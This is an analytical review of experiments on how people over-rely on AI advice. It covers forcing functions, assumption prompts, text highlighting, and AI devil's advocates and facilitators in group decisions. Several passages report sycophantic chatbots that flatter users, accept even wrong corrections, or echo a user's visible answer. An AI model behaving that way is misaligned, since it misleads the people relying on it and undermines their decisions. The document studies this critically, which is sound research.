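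Conlon and Schwardmann found that people do not want more flattery than they already get from chatbots. On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, in a choice that had a small chance of taking effect. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant, but they are still evidence against the idea that more praise always attracts more customers.

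The findings fit together if people like a moderate amount of agreement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with one designed to be objective and two designed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. The ordinary one received the highest average ratings, 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust. The objective one scored 3.76 and 3.73, and people felt it showed them less respect. Its lower scores may partly reflect a cold manner rather than a lack of praise, and the ratings do not separate the two.

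Online discussions of ChatGPT are more divided. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some users complained they could no longer trust its evaluations because it accepted every correction, even wrong ones. Others valued the validation and compared it to what a therapist offers. Complaints about trust appeared in only about 1.3% of the discussions, but this is a poor measure of how many users are being misled, because people who haven't noticed the flattery won't complain about it.

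Companies do not seem to be making their models steadily more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including some that were current in September 2026. Every model raised more supporting than opposing considerations on average, though about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. There has been no significant trend since 2024, which also makes it less likely that Cheng and colleagues' results, from models tested in 2025, are merely out of date.

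Participants also had sensible ideas about when AI would help. Before each decision, Conlon and Schwardmann asked them whether they would rather discuss that task or a later one with a chatbot. They were more inclined to choose the current task when it was complex or had a correct answer, and less inclined when it involved moral concerns. People are less selective outside the experiment. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 said they had asked an AI for relationship advice. In those conversations, the user's partner is usually not present to object.

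## Making people think before they accept an AI suggestion: cognitive forcing functions

If nobody else in the conversation will object to an AI's suggestion, the user has to be the one to re-examine it. Cognitive forcing functions are meant to make the user do this by adding a step between the suggestion and the decision.

Cognitive forcing functions come from medicine. According to *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, doctors often miss a diagnosis because they never consider it or settle too early on a wrong one. In 2003 the emergency physician Pat Croskerry proposed that doctors interrupt their own reasoning at set points, using prompts prepared in advance. One such prompt is the diagnostic time-out, which *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* recommends when a patient treated for asthma fails to improve.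 The doctor should then ask whether the patient has asthma at all, rather than which drug to add.

These methods have a mixed record. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a checklist that improved medical students' diagnoses, but also training in forcing strategies that did not reduce their errors.

### The meal experiment

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied forcing functions to AI advice. For each pictured meal, their 199 participants had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

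There were six conditions. In one, people had no AI. In two others they saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. One of these two versions also stated the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs used the same suggestions and explanations but changed when people saw them:

- Update: people answered without help, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
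- Wait: people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- On demand: people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Each block used one design and had 12 scored questions, three of them with a wrong AI suggestion. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
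|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly named | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but people with no AI still did far better on the questions where the AI was wrong. On these questions, bad advice had lowered the share of people who removed the right ingredient by 41 percentage points, and forcing reduced that loss by 19 points. Across all questions, forcing made no significant difference.

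The experiment also leaves uncertain how much of the improvement came from extra thought. In the on-demand design, someone who never clicked the button could not follow a wrong suggestion, however little they thought about the meal. The experiment does not show which design works best, either. The update design is close to Shaw's advice to form an answer before consulting an AI, but it had no significant advantage over a 30-second wait.

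### Who gained and who liked it

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people least like the designs that reduce overreliance most, but the average ratings support this only weakly. On five-point scales, people found the forcing designs more complex than the immediate suggestions (2.95 against 2.64). They trusted the forcing designs slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but chance could explain both differences. They found the task equally difficult with both.

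The stronger evidence is that people who trusted and liked the system less did better when it was wrong. But this correlation would probably appear under any design, because people who trust an AI are more likely to accept its mistakes.

The trade-off is clearer among people with a high Need for Cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking more. Buçinca and colleagues measured this trait with four questions and split participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the high group, but only from 3% to 6% in the low group, a change that could be due to chance. Yet the high group trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the immediate suggestions and liked them less, while the low group's ratings hardly differed between designs.

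One explanation is that a pause only gives people a chance to think, and those who enjoy thinking use it more. The detailed results partly fit this. Both groups got much better at finding the ingredient to remove, by 21 points in the high group and 17 in the low group. Their gains differed more when they also had to find the best replacement, which took more work. But the high group had more room to improve, since it had followed 77% of the wrong suggestions when they appeared immediately, compared with 50% in the low group. The researchers also reported no direct test of whether the two groups' gains differed.

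Later evidence is less favourable to forcing functions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing functions did not reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low Need for Cognition.

People's tolerance for friction probably depends on what is at stake. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva says he expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate it more, but says consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort.

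### The cost when the AI is right

Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong but did not raise it overall, so it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply a drop of about 5 points. With immediate suggestions, people removed the right ingredient on 56% of all 12 questions and on 8% of the three where the AI was wrong, so they must have been right about 72% of the time on the other nine. The same calculation gives 67% for the forcing designs.

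As with the choice between checking and deferring, the extra step raises accuracy only if the AI is wrong often enough. With a gain of 19 points when the AI is wrong and a loss of 5 when it is right, the AI has to be wrong more than about 21% of the time (5 / 24). The simulated AI was wrong 25% of the time, just above that threshold.

Suppose a company imposes the 30-second wait on 1,000 suggestions from a more reliable AI, and these gains and losses stay the same.

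| | AI wrong 25% of the time | AI wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 250 | 20 |
| Right answers gained where the AI is wrong | 48 | 4 |
| Right answers lost where the AI is right | 38 | 49 |
| Net change in right answers | +10 | −45 |
| Total waiting time | 8 h 20 min | 8 h 20 min |
| Waiting time per right answer gained | about 11 min | about 2 h 10 min |

The 5-point loss is the least certain figure here, because it comes from rounded averages and the researchers did not test it. But even if the loss were zero, each correction would cost about twelve times as much with the more reliable AI. At $50 an hour, the waiting would cost roughly $9 per correction with the worse AI and $110 with the better one. A hospital would gladly pay $110 to avoid missing a fracture, but few people would pay that much to choose a better lunch.

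The obvious response is to impose the pause less often. The asthma time-out, for example, happens only when treatment fails. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision substantially. That requires predicting which cases those are, and an AI's confidence is an imperfect guide because an AI can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

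The gain also depends on whether the person can notice the error. People with no AI found the right ingredient about half the time on the questions the AI got wrong, so a pause could bring out knowledge that many of them had. The manager planning a September launch, however, does not know when schools buy software, and waiting 30 seconds will not change that. If she has to answer first, she will write "September", and a chatbot that also suggests September will seem to confirm her answer.

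Answering first carries a further risk with a sycophantic chatbot, which may agree with the manager's answer if it can see it. The simulated AI did not pose this risk because its suggestions did not depend on participants' answers. The manager would do better to write her answer where the chatbot cannot see it.

### Rejecting correct advice

An experiment with logic puzzles shows what can happen when people commit themselves before they see the AI's answer. Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, gave students 19 puzzles and a simulated chatbot that answered 13 correctly. Its first nine answers were all right, which was meant to build trust. Everyone first answered each puzzle alone, and then followed one of three procedures:

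- Individuals saw the chatbot's answer and had two minutes to give a final one.
- AI-first teams of four saw the chatbot's answer and then discussed the puzzle for two minutes.
- Group-first teams of four discussed the puzzle for one minute and agreed on an answer. They then saw the chatbot's answer and had one more minute to decide.

The group-first teams were less likely than the AI-first teams to abandon a right answer for a wrong one from the chatbot, but more likely to keep a wrong answer when the chatbot had the right one. They finished with 75% of the puzzles right, against 79% for the AI-first teams, 69% for individuals, and 68% for the chatbot alone.

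Natali and colleagues suspect that the early discussion entrenched the group's view. This is plausible, but the experiment is far too small to establish it, with six teams in its description and seven in its statistics. The group-first teams also started from a weaker position. Before any discussion, their combined individual answers were right 50% of the time, compared with 58% for the AI-first teams, so they improved more. They also had only half as long to consider the chatbot's answer. A fairer test would give both kinds of team equal time after the AI's answer appears.

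#### Examples instead of a verdict

The same research group in Milan tried two other kinds of friction. In each experiment, 16 orthopaedic doctors examined 18 spine X-rays for fractures.

In one experiment, doctors diagnosed an X-ray first, and an AI system then showed them three similar past cases with known diagnoses, two that matched the doctor's answer and one that did not. The system never gave its own diagnosis, so doctors could not accept a wrong one, but they also could not benefit from a right one. Their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They corrected 11 of their 61 wrong diagnoses and changed 5 of their 227 right ones to wrong ones.

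As with the confirming chatbot in the number-rule experiment, the doctor's own answer determined which examples appeared, and two of the three always supported it. Doctors could learn something only from how closely each past case resembled the new X-ray. When doctors' confidence changed, it rose about two thirds of the time.

In the other experiment, the doctors first saw the AI's diagnosis, then two similar X-rays to which the AI had given the same diagnosis, one correctly and one incorrectly. This was meant to make them ask whether the AI could be wrong this time too. They changed only about 4% of their decisions, more often for the worse than for the better, and some experienced doctors abandoned correct diagnoses. Because the doctors always saw one success and one failure, the pair didn't show how often the AI was right and could raise doubt about any diagnosis, including a correct one.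 The more experienced doctors nevertheless rated this help as more useful than their junior colleagues did.

Acceptance may therefore be a smaller obstacle among professionals than the meal experiment suggests, as Riva expected. The Milan researchers and colleagues in Switzerland also asked 11 radiologists to compare a system that gave one diagnosis with one that offered three or four possible diagnoses and evidence for each. The radiologists thought the second system would fit much better into their work and did not find it noticeably harder to use. But the study did not test whether it made their diagnoses more accurate, and the experienced doctors in the X-ray experiment show that people can value friction that does not help them.

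### Asking about the AI's assumptions

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that, unlike a delay, gave people something specific to think about. One was a direct question about premises.

Their 214 participants reviewed AI work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a meeting. For each task, the AI provided a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One had an incorrect step, one lacked an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, and then did one of the following:

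- None: they clicked "Proceed".
- Assumptions: they chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI might have assumed, either from a list or in their own words.
- WhatIf: they chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- Both: they answered the Assumptions prompt and then the WhatIf prompt.

Afterwards they rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for the planted errors.

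People given the Assumptions prompt accepted faulty work significantly less often than those given the WhatIf prompt. They also rejected good work least often, although that difference was not significant. So there was no sign that asking about assumptions just made people suspicious of all work.

But no prompt led to significantly less overreliance than clicking "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues fairly rank the Assumptions prompt as the most effective of those they tested, but the main results don't show that it is better than having no prompt. The comparison was demanding because, unlike most people who accept an AI draft at work, even the participants without a prompt had to rate the work twice and write feedback, with a possible bonus for doing it well.

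The paper's appendix contradicts its main results in two ways. In a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the Assumptions group has the lowest accuracy, 33%, compared with 52% for the group without a prompt. People also do better on the tasks with planted errors in this model, but worse in the main results. Both contradictions would disappear if wrong answers were accidentally counted as right in the model. The paper does not mention such an error, so the advantage of the Assumptions prompt needs to be confirmed before anyone relies on it.

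Participants rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. It also took more mental effort than the Assumptions prompt.

Interviews with 12 other people show more clearly how asking about assumptions can help. One participant skimmed a draft and did not know where to begin checking it. The prompt sent them back to a step in the plan that seemed to rely on information missing from the source document, and a premise like that can make a plausible draft useless.

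However, GPT-4o wrote the assumptions on the list, so a premise it left out would come up only if the participant thought of it. For the September launch, a chatbot might list assumptions about the budget and the sales staff but none about when schools buy. The manager could then complete the exercise carefully and still miss the most important premise.

### Speed bumps in generated text

Another approach is to mark the places that need checking. Stackpole, in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, describes an experiment by researchers at MIT and the consulting firm Accenture. Participants used generative AI to write two executive summaries of company profiles. An experimental tool marked the AI's text in up to three ways:

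- Purple marked text that matched terms in the prompt, internal databases or public information.
- Orange marked statements that might be untrue.
- Blue marked information from the prompt that the AI had left out, which appeared below the text.

Some participants saw all three kinds of highlighting, some saw two and some saw none. The researchers concluded that two kinds gave the best balance. Participants who saw two examined the text more carefully for errors and omissions, and did not take significantly longer. Stackpole doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the improvement, so this result is hard to compare with the others.

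The highlights, which the researchers call speed bumps, do more than slow readers down. An orange highlight marks a particular sentence as possibly wrong, which a 30-second wait cannot do. If the highlights are accurate, they could help even someone who would not have found the error alone. They could also mislead, because a reader who gets used to orange marks may assume an unmarked sentence has been checked, and a purple mark shows only that the text matches something, which may itself be wrong. The experiment compared highlighted text with plain text, so it cannot separate the effect of slowing readers down from the effect of showing them where to look.

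Participants with highlights were no more likely to say the highlights had made them more accurate. Gosline, who led the work at MIT, takes this as a sign that people overestimate their ability to find AI errors themselves. If she is right, few users would turn on such a tool voluntarily, and organisations would have to build it into their procedures.

### When the extra step becomes a formality

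Any step that people repeat often enough may become automatic. The closest evidence comes from a medical checklist tested without AI. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, gave doctors and medical students ten written cases designed to provoke errors. Half of the participants also had to complete an on-screen checklist called SLOW for each case. It prompted them to ask whether they were sure, what they might be lacking, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst case would be.

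People with the checklist solved 2.8 cases on average, and people without it solved 3.1. The checklist did not slow people down significantly, as those who had it took about 24.5 minutes in total, compared with 22.7 for the others. O'Sullivan and Schofield wondered whether some participants had clicked through the checklist.

In separate interviews, doctors and students who used the checklist while thinking aloud responded much better. Many reconsidered the case, and their plans for the patient became safer even when the diagnosis did not improve. They may have taken the checklist more seriously because a researcher was listening. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, because it ended with 76 usable participants instead of the planned 168.

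If people started clicking through the checklist within half an hour, habituation could be a serious problem in daily work. But the trial did not measure habituation directly, because it did not follow the same people as they used the checklist for weeks. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes and the writing experiment about an hour, so neither shows what happens when someone sees the same prompt for the hundredth time. People could spend a compulsory 30-second wait reading their e-mail, and those who must answer first could type anything. Prompts that appear only when something has gone wrong, like the asthma time-out, may hold people's attention longer because they are rarer.

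An AI could also offer two competing suggestions instead of one that people can accept without thinking. In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza describe a study in which doctors and medical students see two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive argument. Either one system presents both diagnoses, or two systems each argue for a different one. Participants have to choose between them, but a hurried doctor could still choose whichever argument sounds more confident. Fregosi and colleagues were still collecting data when they described the study.

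## An AI facilitator that plays devil's advocate in group decisions

A member of a group can rely on colleagues to raise some of the objections that someone deciding alone would have to think of. Groups often lose this advantage because members keep their doubts to themselves. The psychologist Irving Janis described this as groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), a study of foreign-policy decisions and fiascoes.

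A traditional remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option whether or not they believe the argument. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, review evidence that this can improve decisions, but that dissent is most powerful when sincere. People who play the part may worry about being accepted by the group, and *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that they can produce superficial arguments for views they don't hold. An AI has no standing in the group to lose, so it can object without that worry. But this does not obviously make its dissent sincere, since an AI told to object is also playing a part.

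### Arguing with the group or with its AI adviser

Chiang and colleagues tested AI devil's advocates on 350 people in 120 small groups. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person first made a prediction alone and then saw an AI model's prediction. The group then discussed the case, and the majority view became its decision. In four of the five conditions, a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate. It argued against either the group's initial majority or the AI model's prediction, and either posted three short critiques at the start or took part throughout.

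Of the four versions tested, only the one that argued against the AI model throughout made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no devil's advocate, and only narrowly (p = .047). With four tests, there was nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one version would pass the usual threshold even if none of them worked. Accuracy also improved mainly for the kinds of defendant the AI model had seen in training, so the devil's advocate seems to have helped least where the model was most often wrong. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few prior offences out of the training data, and the model was right about only 37.5% of these defendants in the experiment, compared with 62.5% of the others.

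People in the most accurate condition also gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and their group's teamwork. A company that chose between these tools based on how staff felt about the meetings might well reject the one that made groups most accurate.

### Facts that only one member knows

Everyone in the reoffending experiment read the same profile of the defendant, so an objection could make them reconsider the facts but not bring out new ones. In a hidden profile task, a group can find the best option only by pooling facts that members hold privately.

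Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) used such a task in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. Groups of three chose among candidates for a professorship, knowing that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. This table shows the number of those ratings by who could see them.

| Who could see the ratings | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
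| Everyone | 1 (citations) | 1 (publications) | 2 (service, conferences) |
| Only participant 1 | 2 (mentorship, teaching) | 0 | 0 |
| Only participant 2 | 0 | 2 (funding, interdisciplinarity) | 0 |
| Only participant 3 | 1 (collaborations) | 0 | 1 (research coverage) |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Participant 1 sees three exceptional ratings for A, one for B and two for C, so they favour A. Counting the same way, participant 2 favours B and participant 3 favours C. Nobody has made a mistake, but participant 2 has to hear about all three of A's privately known strengths before A overtakes B by four to three.

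Groups often fail at this because they spend too much time discussing facts that everybody already knows. The September launch would be a hidden profile if a colleague in accounts had noticed that schools order in April but did not realise that this mattered to the plan.

### How the facilitator chooses when to object

Córdova and colleagues randomly assigned 138 groups to three conditions of 46 groups each: no facilitator, an AI facilitator that wrote to the whole group, or an AI facilitator that wrote to each member privately. The members chatted by text for at least five minutes and then voted separately. Each earned a $1.50 bonus if all three members voted for the right candidate.

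The facilitator worked in two stages, both using GPT-5:

1. The system checked the chat for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, a scoring model rated three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be at that moment. These were a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's-advocate message. The devil's-advocate score rose when members agreed quickly without exploring alternatives, and fell when they were already disagreeing or had just received a challenge.
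2. If the highest score was above 70, a writing model produced that intervention in fewer than 75 words. A devil's-advocate message named the current favourite, picked a rival and gave reasons for choosing the rival. If somebody posted in the meantime, the system discarded the message and started again.

The researchers did not train a model specially to intervene, as other projects have, but relied on written instructions.

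The facilitator had access only to the candidate ratings that members mentioned, so it could not steer a group towards A. However, in the version that wrote to the whole group, its instructions listed the topics on which each member had private information, such as mentorship and teaching for participant 1. This gave it an advantage, since a real team seldom has such a list, and not knowing who knows what is a large part of the team's problem.

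### More right answers and more agreement

Without a facilitator, 32.6% of groups voted unanimously for the right candidate, compared with 56.5% with either kind of facilitator. Córdova and colleagues report the rise in unanimity for any candidate only as odds ratios, 4.11 for private messages and 4.75 for messages to the group. With 46 groups in each condition, these correspond to 23 unanimous groups without a facilitator, 37 with private messages and 38 with group messages. Subtracting the correct votes leaves 8, 11 and 12 groups, respectively, that agreed on a wrong candidate.

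| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split vote | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of unanimous votes that were wrong | 35% | 30% | 32% |
| Private facts about A that members disclosed, on average | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Oddly, a method partly meant to delay agreement produced much more of it. Members of facilitated groups also wrote nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate, relative to how much their groups talked. This need not be a failure, because a group that has dealt with an objection has a better reason to agree. But about a third of unanimous votes were wrong in every condition, so there is little sign that the facilitator made agreement better founded.

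With private messages, 14 fewer groups split their votes than with no facilitator, 11 more chose the right candidate, and 3 more chose a wrong one. That is an improvement if a split vote is as bad as a wrong choice, as it was for participants who wanted the bonus. In a real hiring committee, a split vote has some value that a unanimous vote for the wrong person lacks, because it shows that something is unresolved and the committee can ask for more information before it appoints anyone.

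The payment may have contributed to the agreement. Since a split vote earned nothing, a member who still preferred B had good reason to join the other two in voting for A. The devil's-advocate messages may have made this easier, because they began by stating which candidate the group currently favoured. The scoring also counted a two-to-one vote for A as a failure. If the facilitators mostly turned correct majorities into unanimous votes, their benefit under ordinary majority voting would be smaller than the headline figures suggest.

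#### Right answers without shared reasons

Córdova and colleagues also checked whether each member had grounds for choosing A by the end of the discussion. They counted the exceptional ratings that the member had received at the start or learned about in the chat. Of the 52 facilitated groups that unanimously chose A, only 23 had grounds for all three members, and six had grounds for none. Of the 15 correct groups without a facilitator, nine had grounds for all three members, and one had grounds for none.

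By this measure, therefore, in more than half of the facilitated groups' correct decisions, at least one member agreed without being able to say why A was best. The measure probably overstates the problem, because someone could write that A had three exceptional ratings without naming them, and colleagues could reasonably rely on that total. Still, some of these groups may have reached a false agreement that happened to be right.

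#### Which part of the facilitator helped

The experiment did not test the summaries, devil's-advocate messages and nudges separately, so it cannot show that playing devil's advocate improved the outcomes. Nearly every participant in the facilitated groups saw a summary. In the private version, 56% of participants received devil's-advocate messages and 22% received nudges. In the group version, the figures were 76% and 59%.

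The summaries, rather than the objections, may well explain the result. They listed how many exceptional ratings the members had mentioned for each candidate, and the best candidate was defined as the one with the most. A running count would have helped even if the facilitator had never raised an objection. No such count exists for the launch decision, because nobody has told the manager how to weigh a head teacher's opinion against last year's orders.

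The two versions may also have worked differently. Groups that received shared messages disclosed significantly more private facts about A than groups with no facilitator. Groups that received private messages did not, but their rate of repeating facts that everyone knew was only about half as high, after adjusting for how much they discussed. Participants preferred the shared facilitator on nearly every question about its usefulness, and some who got private messages disliked that their colleagues were reading something different.

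*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event, again with facts divided among the members. A facilitator running on GPT-4o got members to share more information, mainly by drawing in the least engaged, but neither it nor a human facilitator had a significant effect on the final decision. Córdova and colleagues suggest that their own facilitator did better because it addressed information overload and early agreement as well as unequal participation. Their facilitator also used a newer model on a task with a simple counting rule, and the two experiments do not show which difference mattered.

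The facilitator was meant to challenge quick agreement whether the group had chosen well or badly, so its challenges could help only by getting members to recall, share or compare what they already knew. In the launch meeting, if the facilitator challenged September, the colleague in accounts might mention the April orders. A facilitator that waits for signs of agreement in the chat may also miss disagreement that nobody has noticed.

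### Groups with a junior member

The participants in the hiring task were strangers of equal rank, so they risked little by objecting to a colleague. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) made dissent riskier. They put 96 people into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Participants believed that the seniors would decide whether the junior received part of the payment, though everyone was eventually paid the same amount.

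Each group made two decisions, one about promoting an employee and one about choosing a contractor. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a more ambitious one. Every group made one decision without AI and the other with one of two systems based on GPT-4o:

- **Counterarguments.** After every eight messages, the AI questioned the majority's view in its own words.
- **Relayed messages.** The AI did the same, but the junior could also send it private objections, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel.

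*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had proposed the relay as a way to protect juniors from social pressure. In the experiment it made them feel worse. These are the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | No AI | Counterarguments | Relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable expressing opinions | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
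| Felt they influenced the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Satisfied with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |

Juniors were significantly more satisfied and felt less marginalised with counterarguments, but they did not feel significantly safer about speaking up. They did worse on all five measures with relayed messages, while the seniors' ratings barely changed.

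Interviews suggest why the relay failed. One senior said of the AI's contributions, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior wasn't personally affected when seniors ignored a counterargument the AI had written itself, but when they ignored a relayed message, the junior knew they had dismissed his or her own opinion. Juniors also had to follow the discussion while writing private messages, then wait for the AI's next turn. They wrote somewhat more with the relay than without AI, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

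The AI also had the old problem of seeming insincere. Seniors noticed that its position shifted with the group's consensus, and they took its arguments less seriously as a result. An advocate designed to always oppose the current favourite will change its position whenever the favourite changes.

Only 12 juniors used each system, so the exact figures are uncertain. An earlier paper, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), reports similar benefits from counterarguments, but its figures for the groups with AI are identical to those in the later paper. It appears to describe the same 12 groups, so it does not count as a replication. It also reports that the juniors in those groups rated their comfort at 3.67 without AI. The average for all 24 juniors was 4.25, which implies that the 12 who used the relay started at about 4.8. Their comfort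 then fell by about 1.7 points, more than the table suggests.

Neither system appears to have changed many decisions. Groups followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, and Lee and colleagues describe the final decisions with counterarguments as largely unchanged. Neither task had a correct answer, so nobody can say how often the groups should have followed the juniors' preference instead.

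The juniors' greater satisfaction with counterarguments is therefore hard to interpret. They may have been pleased that somebody raised their concerns, which is a benefit even if the group decides against them. But an unanswered objection can also make a decision feel better tested than it was. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring each member to reply briefly to a counterargument before the group finalizes its decision. They have not tested this, and a hurried senior could reply carelessly.

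### Language models as stand-ins for dissenters

A manager with no colleagues willing to object might try to simulate some. She could ask one copy of a chatbot to play a head teacher, another a finance director and a third a rival publisher, and have them discuss the September launch. This would be useful only if the simulated people disagreed roughly as much as real ones do.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) tested this with the card selection task, another puzzle devised by Wason. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose which cards they need to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, because only an odd number behind the E or a vowel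 behind the 7 could break the rule. Many people choose the 4, but nothing behind it could break the rule.

Shao took 100 groups from an existing collection of online discussions in which people had answered the puzzle alone, talked about it and answered again. For each participant, he created an AI agent that started from that person's first answer. The agents then held their own discussion. They ran on a DeepSeek model in either chat or reasoning mode.

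The AI groups agreed far more often than the human groups. In the 45 groups where every human participant posted, 51.1% of the human groups ended with identical answers, compared with 85.2% of the AI groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, because about a fifth of the human participants never posted. Counting their last recorded answers makes human agreement look rarer than it was. A different way of handling the silent members, covering 98 groups, gave almost the same gaps.

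Shao also replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", so the models could not recall the well-known answer. The next table covers all 100 groups and includes the silent members, which lowers the human figures.

| | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human groups | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| AI groups, chat mode | 54.0% | 32.0% |
| AI groups, reasoning mode | 84.0% | 12.0% |
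| Chat mode, reworded cards | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Reasoning mode, reworded cards | 24.7% | 74.0% |

The reasoning mode looks like an excellent problem-solver on the familiar puzzle. On the reworded puzzle, its answers were unanimous just as often, but three quarters of those unanimous answers were wrong, so agreement was almost useless as a sign that an answer was right.

The agents were also poor at holding a minority view. Only 34.6% in chat mode and 17.1% in reasoning mode kept their assigned answer throughout. Giving up a wrong answer is sensible when solving a puzzle, but if a simulated finance director drops her objection after two rounds, the manager learns little about what a real one would do. Telling the agents to stay in character reduced unanimity in chat mode from 98.7% to 81.7%. Reminding them of their starting answer on every turn did not reduce it further.

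These results come from one puzzle, although a second model, Qwen3-14B, also agreed more than people did. In a small follow-up with five classroom groups discussing the ethics of using AI in hiring, the agents changed their opinions less readily than the students had. Simulated groups therefore don't always agree too much, and it is safer to assume that the amount of disagreement among them is a poor guide to the amount among people.

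The results are not direct evidence against the facilitator in the hiring task, which challenged real people and took no position that it could abandon. They do suggest that groups of AI advisers are more useful when the advisers can't see one another's messages. When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another, unanimity in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, and the share of unanimous answers that were wrong fell from about 37% to 15%. In reasoning mode, the agents still agreed 91% of the time with messages hidden, and all of those unanimous answers were right. When the messages were visible, about 12% of the unanimous answers in that mode were wrong.

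The manager would therefore do better to collect the advisers' answers separately than to let them discuss the launch and report a verdict. But advisers who answer separately can still make the same error, and Shao did not repeat this comparison with the reworded cards, where the reasoning mode often gave the same wrong answer.

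## Training a model to prompt reflection: the Frictional Agent Alignment Framework

The facilitator in the hiring task was a general-purpose model following written instructions. In *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small model for a similar job. The model reads a group's conversation, looks for conflicting beliefs, and asks a question meant to get people to re-examine the evidence without giving them the answer.

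### Frictive states and friction interventions

A frictive state arises when one collaborator believes a claim relevant to the task and another sees evidence against it. Many such conflicts are harmless. A state is functionally frictive if the lack of common ground delays the task, or creates a serious risk of failure unless the group resolves it. The disputed claim is then much like a load-bearing premise, except that someone must already doubt it.

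A friction intervention is a remark that prompts people to re-examine their beliefs and assumptions against the available evidence. It need not take a side in the conflict.

Nath and colleagues give an example from the Weights Task, in which three people use a balance scale to work out the weights of five coloured blocks, knowing at the start only that the red block weighs 10 grams. In one recorded conversation, the group had decided that the blue block weighed 10 grams and the green one 20, but was unsure about yellow and purple. One participant proposed that all the weights were multiples of ten. The preferred intervention was to point out that the purple block seemed heavier and ask, "should we double-check the increments of ten assumption?" A rejected alternative was to suggest that the weights might be random, which could have led the group to stop looking for a pattern.

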